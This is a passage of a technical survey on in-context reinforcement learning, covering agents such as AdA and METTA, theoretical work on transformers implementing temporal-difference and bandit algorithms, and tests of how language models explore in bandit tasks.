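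Tasks in XLand 2.0 differ in far more than their controls. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind built this program, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), to generate three-dimensional worlds with games to play in them. It can produce more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. Each game has a goal and a set of rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. When a game hides some or all of its rules, the player has to experiment.

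Bauer and colleagues' adaptive agent, AdA, receives first-person images of this world and earns reward only when it satisfies the goal. It gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task and keeps its memory between them. They trained it by reinforcement learning for 100 billion steps, with one to six attempts per task. The method was much like RL², but with a transformer. Most random tasks were too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, so an automatic curriculum picked tasks at the edge of its ability from a pool of 25 billion.

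AdA then attempted 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, without demonstrations or weight updates. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of them, and the largest gain came between the first attempt and the second. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it found the solution or a dead end. On later attempts it collected the right objects more efficiently. By the eighth attempt, its performance was close to that of a copy whose weights had been fine-tuned on the test tasks.

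Bauer and colleagues also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to human players. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few attempts. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing how fast each side improved is more reliable than comparing the scores themselves.

Larger models, longer memories and more training tasks all helped:

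| What grew | Range | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, with larger gains when the agent had more attempts |
| Memory | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, even after the whole history already fitted |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher scores, with a larger gain for the larger model |

The gains were greatest on tasks where the agent scored poorly. The trends for model size and memory were roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, as they are for language models. The larger model gained more from additional tasks, which suggests that large networks overfit more easily when the pool of tasks is small.

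When trained from scratch, however, the largest transformer did much worse than one with 23 million parameters. It overtook the smaller network only when it also imitated a smaller, already trained agent for the first 4 billion frames of training. Bauer and colleagues add that the largest model may not be the best choice given how much computation it needs. They ran each comparison with a single random seed.

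Most of AdA's test tasks were new samples from its training distribution, so its scores are mainly evidence of generalisation within a very large family of tasks. AdA may have recognised parts of the test tasks, since every rule has a form that it met in training, but it is unlikely to have recognised whole tasks because there are so many possible combinations. Its failures are consistent with this explanation. Humans could solve a task called Spacer Tool, which requires moving one object with another, but AdA could not, and such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

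### New kinds of task

Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or turning a faucet. Its ML1 benchmark uses a single task and varies only the positions of the objects and goals. In ML45, networks train on 45 tasks and are tested on five others. ML10 is a smaller version that also keeps the training and test tasks separate. In early 2025, Moeini and colleagues listed several successes on ML1. The success they cited on ML45 was on new variations of the 45 training tasks, not on the five held-out tasks.

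In October 2026, Najar and colleagues reported success rates above 50% on the held-out tasks of both ML10 and ML45, where METTA outperformed the other methods by up to about 40%. All the methods had the same limited training budget, so the others might narrow the gap with longer training.

METTA has two kinds of memory. Its memory within an episode is a small network that takes a gradient step as each new observation arrives. These steps train the network to predict one transformed version of its input from another, without using the reward as a target. The network's weights reset to their starting values at the start of each episode. Its memory across episodes holds one summary of each past attempt, and METTA looks up the relevant summaries when it chooses an action.

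METTA isn't strictly a frozen model, because it takes gradient steps during the test. But when Najar and colleagues switched those steps off, performance on ML10 hardly changed, so the ML10 result doesn't depend on them. The summaries of past attempts mattered more. Without them, success on the held-out ML10 tasks stayed at around 30%.

That is in-context improvement on new kinds of job, but the context had to supply only limited information. In ML10 and ML45 the network can see the coordinates of the goal, and Najar and colleagues say that adapting to ML10 mainly means identifying the kind of job. They also found that the network's internal representations of test jobs lay close to those of related training jobs, which they take as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation. The same result would also be expected if the network recognised the nearest training job and reused the skill.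 Success on half of the held-out tests shows that skills transfer between jobs, but not that the network worked out a new skill by trial and error.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in Minigrid, a set of small grid puzzles with doors, keys and lava. They trained one network on six types of puzzle and tested it on four others. On the new types, it improved from early to later episodes, and it adapted faster and earned more reward than networks trained by Algorithm Distillation and its variants. However, the new types share some elements with the training types. For example, DoorKey, a test puzzle, and Unlock, a training puzzle, both involve a locked door. Zhang and colleagues say their evidence comes mostly from Minigrid and leave broader changes of environment to future work.

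The recent multi-domain models widen the range of training in a different way. Vintix II trains on far more varied tasks than XLand, but on only 209 of them, compared with XLand's 25 billion. Kirsch's results suggest that the number of tasks matters too, because a network trained on few tasks can succeed by recognising them. Randomly altering tasks is an easy way to create more of them, and it enabled the most ambitious transfer so far.

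### New games and new bodies

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, applied the idea behind their digit experiment to robot control. Their method builds on Algorithm Distillation:

1. Train an ordinary agent with PPO and save its experience after each update.
2. Keep only the data from every third update, say, so that the remaining record shows faster improvement.
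3. Make many altered copies of the record. Each copy multiplies all observations by one random matrix and all actions by another, and leaves the rewards alone.
4. Train a transformer to predict the actions in these copies, freeze it, and test it on other robots.

In slightly simplified notation, copy j turns each recorded step (s, a, r) into (Sⱼs, Aⱼa, r), where Sⱼ and Aⱼ are the random matrices. In the original record, a given input might always be the angle of one leg, and the network could learn to rely on that. Because the same input means something different in each altered copy, the network has to infer from the record what its inputs mean and which actions lead to reward, as it does when it controls an unfamiliar body.

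After training on Ant, a four-legged walker, the agent could solve Cartpole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. The paper also lists Reacher (a simple arm) and HalfCheetah among the robots absent from training. The agent learned from its own attempts, without demonstrations. The Cartpole result is harder to explain as task recognition than any of the others, because a walking policy is of little use for balancing a pole.

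The result needs more support. Kirsch and colleagues presented it at workshops, and in their slides they labelled the transfer between robots "Early results!" Cartpole is also much simpler than Ant, so success in this direction is weak evidence that transfer would work in the other. The network's speed also can't be compared directly with PPO's. If the record keeps only every third update, the PPO agent that produced it trained for about three times as long as the record suggests.

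The usual benchmark for new games is Procgen, a collection of 16 two-dimensional video games with levels generated by a program. Most tests on it use new levels of familiar games. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained on 400 levels of each of three games and tested on 20 others. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) instead held out entire games in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*. Their transformer learned from recorded play and could then use a handful of expert demonstrations to play a game it had never seen, with no change to its weights. It did the same for held-out tasks in MiniHack, a set of dungeon-game challenges. Raparthy and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had done either.

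Their experiments identified several things that helped:

- larger models and datasets
- a greater variety of training tasks
- more randomness in the environment
- "burstiness", which means that a training sequence often contains several trajectories from the same task

Burstiness probably helps because it makes an earlier trajectory useful for predicting the actions in a later one. Randomness may help because it prevents the network from succeeding by copying the demonstration move for move.

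Learning from demonstrations is much closer to few-shot learning than to trial and error, since the demonstrations show the network how to play well. Moeini and colleagues point out that these methods need expert play at test time and can't use the network's own poor attempts instead. The successes they found on Procgen without demonstrations were on the training games with modest changes, such as a different starting position or different textures.

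AdA can use demonstrations but doesn't need them. Bauer and colleagues let a fine-tuned agent control the first attempt while AdA received the same observations. AdA then scored higher than it did without help, regardless of how many attempts it had, but still lower than the demonstrator. Its training had never included such demonstrations. Human demonstrations worked very well on some tasks, but they could not make up for skills that AdA's training had not covered.

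### Long episodes, rare rewards and real robots

A standard transformer's computation grows with the square of the history's length, so for ten attempts of 500 steps it is proportional to 5,000 squared, or 25 million. METTA compares each step only with its summaries of past episodes, which reduces that figure to about 50,000. In Najar and colleagues' measurements with 500-step episodes, METTA took 2.2 milliseconds per decision. TrMRL, a transformer that reads the history step by step, took 9.2 milliseconds, and another transformer method, ECET, took 105 when it used 25 episodes. With a history of 100 steps, TrMRL was about twice as fast as METTA, so METTA is faster only in longer tasks.

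An agent needs training over enough attempts to benefit from a larger memory. When AdA was trained with at most six attempts per task, it stopped improving after 13. Bauer and colleagues found that a larger memory did not help this version, because it had not learned to use one. After training with up to 24 attempts per task, the agent kept adapting through episodes of more than 30 minutes, and the larger memory did help.

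Rare rewards cause a different problem. Until the agent finds one, the record tells it only where the reward isn't. Najar and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, a 7 × 7 maze where the only reward is for reaching a goal at least ten steps away. They trained on 100 combinations of start and goal and tested on 24 others. Partway through training, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode |
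|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |

An overlap of 1 means the agent visited exactly the same squares in both episodes. Repeating a route is sensible once it has led to the goal, but TrMRL and ECET had much lower success rates and often returned to places they had already searched. METTA's success on the test mazes dropped sharply without its gradient steps, and the same happened on an ML1 pushing task with a hidden goal. METTA's advantage in these harder searches therefore came partly from temporary weight changes during the test.

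For tasks with rare rewards, Moeini and colleagues cite two proposals that go further than RL² by counting only the rewards of later episodes in training, so the agent is free to use the early ones to search.

In February 2025 Moeini and colleagues wrote that in-context reinforcement learning had worked only in simulated environments. That was slightly too strong if the term includes older work on meta-learning. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2019 OpenAI project that meta-learned a policy for a robot hand in simulation and transferred it to a physical hand. But that project covered one skill on one robot and did not test whether a network could learn a variety of new tasks in the real world. Little seems to have changed on that point, since Najar and colleagues and the October 2026 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper both report experiments only in simulation.

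## What learning algorithm do these networks carry out?

Researchers don't yet know which learning algorithm most of these networks carry out. The answer is clearest for small, simplified transformers that learn to predict future reward. Their trained weights closely match the ones needed for temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Some networks that choose actions perform about as well as a known algorithm but fail tests that the algorithm would pass.

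Research on this question makes three separate claims:

- A transformer can represent an algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out.
- Training finds such a setting.
- A trained network behaves as the algorithm would.

A network may be able to represent a learning algorithm but never learn it, or it may earn the same reward as that algorithm through a different calculation.

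### What a transformer can represent

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved that transformers can closely approximate three algorithms with near-optimal regret:

- LinUCB handles bandits in which payouts depend on known features of the options. It estimates how much each feature is worth, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest total.
- Thompson sampling handles the same kind of bandit by posterior sampling.
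- UCB-VI handles tasks with several steps and a limited number of states. It estimates the value of each action by working backwards from the end of the episode, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

The proofs for LinUCB and UCB-VI cover "soft" versions, which add a little randomness to the choice. The hardest part of LinUCB is fitting the feature values to the record by regression. In the construction, successive layers act as steps of gradient descent on that regression. The descent updates numbers inside the forward pass, so the network's weights stay fixed. The number of layers grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices made. For UCB-VI, the construction needs 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps.

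These constructions can be very large. The UCB-VI proof allows for a number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that compare items in the context) proportional to HS²A, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For a 9 × 9 grid with 20 steps and four actions, HS²A is about 525,000. The LinUCB construction allows up to 40 heads per layer for ten actions. The network that Lin and colleagues trained on a ten-action task had only four, yet its regret came close to LinUCB's over 200 choices. It probably computed its choices differently from the construction in the proof.

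They also proved a limit on how much reward a network can lose by imitating an algorithm imperfectly. The limit shrinks with more training data but grows with the mismatch between the algorithm and the policy that collected the data. Algorithm Distillation has no mismatch because the two are the same, but in DPT it can be very large. If the imitated algorithm always pressed the same one of five buttons and the data came from random presses, the mismatch factor would multiply by five with every press and reach almost 10 million after ten. The limit depends on the square root of this factor. The actual penalty was milder. Networks trained on random presses had higher regret than those trained on better-matched data, but they still imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 presses.

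This guarantee applies only to tasks like those in training. In early experiments, the networks did not generalise well when the rewards shifted or the runs became longer. A network that had learned LinUCB should have generalised better. Lin and colleagues leave open which algorithm their networks had learned.

### Temporal-difference learning, layer by layer

Temporal-difference learning estimates how much future reward to expect from each state. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it makes the update

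v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)].

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the gap between the old estimate, v(s), and a new one based on the reward just received and the discounted value of the next state. The step size α sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose v(s) = 0, v(s′) = 1, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The new value of s is

0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = 0.45.

Like the corridor in the earlier example, s gains value from the state it leads to.

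*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can make these updates in its forward pass, with each layer carrying out one round over the whole record. The proof covers policy evaluation, in which the policy is fixed and the network only predicts how much reward it will bring. It also uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that standard transformers use to turn attention scores into proportions.

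The input is a table with one column for each recorded step, which lists the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. A final column describes the state to be valued. Each layer compares the columns and changes only their bottom entries. In the columns for past steps, the bottom entry starts as the reward and becomes the current temporal-difference error. In the final column, it becomes the negative of the value estimate.

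Suppose the record shows a step from s to s′ with no reward, then a step from s′ to the end with a reward of 1. If each state has its own feature, all values start at zero, and each layer closes half of every gap, the estimates are:

| | v(s) | v(s′) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two layers | 0.225 | 0.75 |

The reward doesn't affect v(s) until the second layer, because each layer passes information back by one step. A shallow network of this kind therefore can't connect a state to a reward many steps later. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method with a 15-layer transformer whose weights they set by hand. Across 300 random tasks, its estimates became more accurate on average as the record grew.

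### Whether training finds these weights

Wang and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 random tasks based on Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. They let every weight change and trained the network only to produce good value estimates. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the hand-made ones except in scale. The same network could have represented a related method called residual gradient, but training consistently led to temporal-difference learning. This is stronger evidence than a match in performance because it comes from the weights.

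The result depended on varied training tasks. Temporal-difference learning did not emerge when the tasks all had the same state features, or when they all had the same starting and transition probabilities. A plausible reason is that the network could then rely on what the tasks had in common, as Kirsch's networks did when they trained on only a few tasks and learned to recognise them.

The theory of training is less complete. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues proved that if the weights enter a certain family, the average training update keeps them there. The family includes weights that carry out temporal-difference learning, but also others, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches the family.

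### One update for each step of reasoning

In the layer-by-layer design, more updates require a deeper network. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) instead use a single layer repeatedly in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*. Here, the chain of thought is a series of numerical estimates, rather than the intermediate reasoning that a language model usually writes before its answer. The network reads the record and its latest estimate, adds an improved estimate to the context, and repeats. With the right weights, each step is exactly one round of temporal-difference updates over the record.

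Xie and colleagues also proved how fast the error falls. After k steps it is at most

C × [(1 − αμ/2)ᵏ × (starting error) + ε²],

where C and μ are constants that depend on the task. The first term shrinks by a fixed proportion with every step. In the worked example, repeating the update while v(s′) stays at 1 gives 0.45, 0.675 and 0.7875, which halves the distance to 0.9 each time.

The second term, ε², is a floor set by the length of the record. Suppose s leads to s′ only half the time and otherwise to a worthless state, so its true value is 0.45. If the record shows s′ after seven of ten visits, the updates settle at 0.63. More reasoning over the same ten visits can't correct this error, but doubling the length of the record roughly halves the floor. The bound holds with high probability if the record is long enough and the step size small enough. It measures the distance from the best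 answer temporal-difference learning could reach with the given features, so it leaves out any error caused by poor features.

Xie and colleagues also proved that, as the number of reasoning steps grows without limit, the required weights are a global minimiser of a pretraining loss, meaning that no other weights have a lower loss. They credit *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a similar result for the layer-by-layer design. But the loss measures how much the estimates would still change under further temporal-difference updates, so any weights that settle on the same estimates also reach the minimum, including weights that carry out temporal-difference learning with a different step size. The proof also fixes most of the weights in advance, and it doesn't show that training finds the minimum.

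The experiment is more encouraging on that last point. Xie and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 versions of Boyan's chain with 16 reasoning steps and let every weight change. The average weights over ten runs came close to the predicted pattern. But like the theory, the experiment covers only policy evaluation in a very small network with linear attention, so it doesn't show that a language model's written reasoning works this way.

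### From predicting reward to improving decisions

To choose well, an agent needs to compare actions as well as predict the reward of a fixed policy. Q-learning makes this comparison possible by updating the value of each action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which assumes the agent will take the best available action next. Like the value-based methods described earlier, it can learn from a record of poor decisions.

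*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can closely approximate one Q-learning update. The first layer compares the possible next actions, and the second updates the values. Because the first layer uses softmax attention, it computes an average weighted towards the best action instead of the exact maximum. Lowering the temperature, τ, brings this average closer to the maximum. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.8, the average is 0.976 at τ = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 at τ = 0.02.

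The closer approximation is harder to learn. In the random tasks that Mo and colleagues analysed, the worst-case number of training steps grows in proportion to 1/τ⁵. Lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.02 would multiply that number by about 3,125. The proof assumes that training starts close to a solution.

When Mo and colleagues trained such a network, it learned the predicted weights and performed about as well as Q-learning on new tasks. Its output unsurprisingly resembled Q-learning, since the training targets came from approximate Q-learning updates. The internal comparison of actions is more informative because the network learned it without being given targets for it, although the researchers had fixed which parts of the input each part could attend to. The network produces updated values, not actions, so exploration has to come from outside the network.

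### Testing for posterior sampling

DPT chooses actions, and in theory an ideally trained version matches posterior sampling. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether trained networks match it in practice. They derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet in these tasks.

The first condition is that equivalent evidence must lead to the same choice probabilities. In a button task with rewards of 0 or 1, the only relevant evidence is how often each button was pressed and how often it gave a 1. The record blue 1, green 0, blue 0, blue 0 should therefore lead to the same probabilities in any order.

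The second condition is that predicted future beliefs must average to the present one. Take the earlier example in which button A pays 60% of the time in a rich room and 40% in a poor one, and the chance of a rich room is 0.6. The chance that A pays on the next press is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it pays, the chance of a rich room rises to about 0.69, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.5. The average is

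0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6,

which is the present belief. If an agent expected its belief to rise on average, it should already have raised it.

To test the first condition, Chen and colleagues changed records without changing the relevant evidence. They sorted the presses from lowest to highest reward, or replaced each button's rewards with different numbers that had the same total. They did this for 5,000 records at a time and tested whether the average change in choice probabilities was zero.

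To test the second, they let a network generate 5,000 possible continuations of one record and compared its current choice probabilities with its average probabilities later in those continuations. DPT can't generate continuations because it doesn't predict rewards, so they built two variants that do. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records produced by Thompson sampling.

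All three networks failed every test of equivalent evidence. DPT′ also failed every test of future beliefs, and GDPT failed nearly all of them:

| Bandit | Buttons | Rewards | Future-belief tests GDPT failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5 | Noisy numbers around an unknown average | 30 of 30 |
| Bernoulli | 5 | 0 or 1 | 28 of 30 |
| Linear | 10 | Noisy numbers whose average depends on two known features | 20 of 20 |

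Chen and colleagues' tables list p-values, many of them below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but with 5,000 records even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value. Working back through the test's formula gives a rough effect size. In DPT's tests of equivalent evidence, the average change ranges from about 0.08 to more than 0.5 times its standard deviation across records. These effects are slight to moderate, but the figures don't measure how many percentage points the choice probabilities moved.

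Sensitivity to order explains only part of the failure. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect them. In the Gaussian bandit, both then passed the sorting test by design but still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the test of future beliefs.

The altered records may exaggerate the problem because they look unusual. Few real records run from the lowest reward to the highest, and the replacement rewards could be almost twice as noisy as those in training. A posterior sampler should handle such records, but the theory behind DPT guarantees that the model matches one only on the kind of data it was trained on.

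DPT′'s failure on future beliefs is also weaker evidence than it looks. DPT′ is trained to predict the best action's reward, so its predictions should be too optimistic when it simulates an action that may not be the best. In the two-room example, even an ideal DPT′'s expected belief in a rich room would rise from 0.6 to about 0.609. GDPT avoids this problem because it is trained on the rewards of the actions taken.

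### Equal performance, different choices

In the Gaussian bandit, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling even though it failed the tests. This is possible because regret depends only on the average payouts of the chosen buttons. Suppose three buttons pay 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 on average, and the choice probabilities after a certain record are:

| | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Expected regret |
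|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Network | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.02 |

The network and Thompson sampling both lose 0.02 per press on average, because each spends 10% of its presses on buttons that give 0.2 less reward than the best one. But they divide those presses differently among the worse buttons, so the network is not following Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues measured such differences with the total variation distance, the smallest share of probability that must move to make two sets of choices match. In this example it is 6%. In their Gaussian experiments with records collected in advance, the distance stayed above zero even when performance was nearly the same.

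A network can have a regret curve similar to that of Thompson sampling while running a different algorithm, so the curve is weak evidence of which algorithm it runs. Someone who only wants good performance on familiar tasks may not need to know. The algorithm matters more when the task changes, because a proof about Thompson sampling doesn't apply to a network that merely earns the same reward in training.

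### Signals inside a language model

Language models are harder to analyse because they are much larger and weren't built around a known algorithm. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for traces of temporal-difference learning in Llama 3 70B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable.

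In the main task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. The first choice never earned a reward directly, so the model had to connect it to the later one. Each run had 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. The model did better than chance and often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted the larger model's choices better than a version of Q-learning that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated past actions.

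Demircan and colleagues then compared the features with the temporal-difference errors of a Q-learning agent. The best-matching feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The correlation alone is modest evidence because they picked the highest among many features. But when they switched that feature off, the model performed significantly worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same block did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

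They found stronger matches in a 5 × 5 grid, where the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents instead of making its own. Four features, each from a different block, correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agents' errors. Switching these off made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off weakly correlated features had very little effect. The model also predicted the same moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards instead of random ones.

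A third task had no rewards. The model read a random walk through a network of places and predicted the next place. Some features again resembled temporal-difference errors, this time in predicting which places would come up later. Switching off one of these features reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The model may therefore use these signals to learn from sequences in general, including those that contain rewards.

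The experiments show that the model uses signals resembling temporal-difference errors. They don't show that it carries out the full update, because Demircan and colleagues did not trace how the model computes these signals or turns them into new values. The team also studied only one model, trained separate autoencoders for each task, and found that Q-learning matched the model's behaviour imperfectly.

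## Do ordinary language models explore when rewards are in the prompt?

Language models that haven't been trained to explore still do so, but unreliably. In 2024, GPT-4 often settled on a poor option after a few tries and never returned to the best one. Newer models, especially those that reason at length before answering, read a record of rewards much more accurately. They are better at reading the record than at deciding what to try next, and several models tested in 2026 did worse than search rules that fit in a few lines of code.

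### Why a greedy choice fails

The hard task that Krishnamurthy and colleagues set has five buttons. One pays with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The Greedy rule presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average so far. It goes wrong at once if the best button pays nothing on its first press while at least one of the others pays. The chance of that is

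0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 0.4 × 0.8704 ≈ 0.35,

where 0.4 is the chance that the best button fails and 0.6⁴ is the chance that all four others fail too. After this start, Greedy never presses the best button again, just as it never went back to green in the two-button example. This happens in about 35% of runs, however long they last.

Greedy can also stop choosing the best button later, after unlucky results. In 48% of 1,000 runs of 100 presses each, greedy never chose the best button in the last 50 presses. The same happened in 2% of runs for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling.

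### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave this task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all released in 2023. They built 32 prompts from five choices:

- a story about pressing buttons or about showing advertisements
- a neutral description, or a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation
- a raw list of past presses, or a summary with each button's average and number of presses
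- a request for one button, or for a probability for each button
- an answer alone, or written reasoning first

They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, the model gives its most likely answer. Most runs lasted 100 presses, and a few lasted 200 or 500. Each press takes a separate query, so the cost limited most tests to 10 or 20 runs per prompt.

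Total reward can be misleading with so few runs. Over ten runs of 100 presses, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt had a higher median reward than either UCB or Thompson sampling, even though in half of the runs it never chose the best button after the halfway point. In other runs, it found that button early and stayed with it. The main measure was therefore the share of runs in which the model stopped choosing the best button for good. Longer runs would not fix this failure, just as they don't for Greedy.

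With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 failed in this way in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 presses long. The results clustered at two extremes, with GPT-4 hardly ever pressing the best button in many runs and pressing it almost every time in a smaller group. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse.

Asking GPT-4 for probabilities instead of a single button prevented this failure, but the model then kept pressing all five buttons at similar rates instead of concentrating on the better ones. Telling whether a model was too greedy or too even-handed required looking at whole runs rather than single choices, because a sensible choice depends on how the record came about. UCB picked the least-tried button 46% of the time when given records of random presses, but only 9% of the time when given records of its own presses.

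### The one prompt that worked

On the hard task, one combination of model and prompt avoided both failures. It used GPT-4 at temperature 0, with the hint, the summary and written reasoning, plus a reminder to reason at the end of the prompt. The other prompts show how much each part mattered:

| Help in GPT-4's prompt | Runs | Presses per run | Runs without the best button in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
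| None | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Hint only | 10 | 100 | 70% |
| Summary only | 10 | 100 | 60% |
| Written reasoning only | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning, without the reminder | 10 | 100 | 30% |
| Hint, reasoning and reminder, with the raw list | 40 | 200 | 12% |
| Hint, summary, reasoning and reminder | 40 | 200 | 3% |

Ten runs are too few to rank the first four prompts, but none of the three aids solved the problem alone. The reminder helped because GPT-4 did not reliably follow the earlier instruction to reason. With the summary, GPT-4 did not have to recognise that it should calculate averages, or do the arithmetic. No test removed only the hint, so its contribution is unknown. With all three aids, GPT-4 switched buttons often and gradually settled on the best one, much as Thompson sampling does.

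A program outside the model writes the summary, which is easy with five buttons because ten numbers hold everything that matters. But suppose a system recommends one of 30 films to each of 200 users. There are 6,000 pairs of user and film but only 200 rewards, so a table of averages would be almost empty. To write a useful summary, the program would have to work out which users have similar tastes, which is much of what the model was supposed to learn. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore interpret their result to mean that GPT-4 could explore when given the right prompt, but might fail in any task too complex to summarise in advance.

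### Help from a bandit algorithm

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on both kinds of task. Its benchmark has 16 bandits with 5 or 20 options, which have either meaningless names, such as "Video AA", or names that describe items of clothing. It also has two film-recommendation tasks, in which each user is described by age, occupation, location and five numbers that represent their taste.

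Besides raw and summarised histories, they tried giving the model the working of UCB. For each option, UCB calculates

average reward + α√(log t / N),

where t is the number of choices so far, N is how often the agent has chosen that option, and α sets how strongly to explore. Take Greedy's bad start from above, 30 presses into the run. The best button has failed on its only press, and another has averaged 0.4 over 26 presses. With α = 1, the totals are

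- best button: 0 + 1.84 = 1.84
- other button: 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76

so UCB would go back to the best button. Nie and colleagues put the two terms for every option into the prompt, which left the model only to add them and pick the largest total. In the film tasks, a program first estimated how each film's rating depends on the user's features, then supplied the matching pair of numbers.

Each method's score was its win rate, the share of comparisons with the other methods in which it earned significantly more reward. A statistical tie did not count as a win.

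| Information in the prompt | Bandits, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Bandits, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Films, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Films, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Summary | 34.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| UCB's two terms | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |

UCB won 90.6% of comparisons on the bandits, and its counterpart for the film tasks won 96.4%. The two terms helped no more than a plain summary on the bandits, but they made a large difference on the film tasks, where no simple summary exists. Gemini 1.5 Pro still did far worse than the algorithm, even when it only had to add the two terms to find the right choice. The much smaller Gemma models won at most about 10% of comparisons on the bandits, whatever help they were given.

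Flash's choices barely improved with experience. Even with a summary, on the bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, it had chosen the best option 9.3% of the time after 100 steps and 10.7% after 1,000. UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0% over the same period. Choosing at random would pick the best option 20% of the time with five options and 5% with twenty.

Adding five sample runs of UCB to the prompt raised Flash's win rate on the bandits to as much as 50.2% but lowered Pro's. Nie and colleagues suspect that the examples disrupted the larger model's written reasoning. Fine-tuning Flash on such runs raised its win rate more, though it changes the weights.

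### Learning labels from right-or-wrong feedback

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different kind of task. In one dataset, Banking77, a model assigns one of 77 labels to a bank customer's question. The feedback shows whether the label was right, but doesn't reveal the correct label if it was wrong. The prompt contains earlier questions, the model's labels and the feedback in words, followed by a new question. The experiments also used four other datasets, with 6 to 150 labels, and ran for 5,000 or 10,000 questions. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out test questions after every 500 questions.

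The simplest method, which kept every past answer in the prompt, did not learn effectively. It worked once the program dropped all the wrong answers and a higher temperature made the model try more labels. Accuracy then rose substantially, but sometimes fell sharply before recovering.

Monea and colleagues made progress steadier on the three datasets with the most labels by drawing a fresh sample of past answers for each new question. Each correct answer had a 10% chance of going into the prompt. A language model's guesses depend on which examples it sees, so changing the examples made it try different labels without a higher temperature. On Banking77, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Across all five datasets, the two successful methods raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by about 29 to 74 percentage points.

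The models barely improved without feedback or with right and wrong swapped. They also learned when the labels were meaningless codes, though less well. On the set with 150 labels, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. Without feedback, the models did not improve on the meaningless codes, so the gain did not come simply from seeing more questions on the same subject.

In the successful versions, the prompt becomes a few-shot prompt, a list of solved examples that the model has built up by guessing. Wrong answers carry much less information than right ones. If all 77 labels are equally likely, a wrong answer still leaves 76 possibilities. That explains why errors help little, but not why including them made performance worse. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their mistakes, which these models did not do because they answered with only a label.

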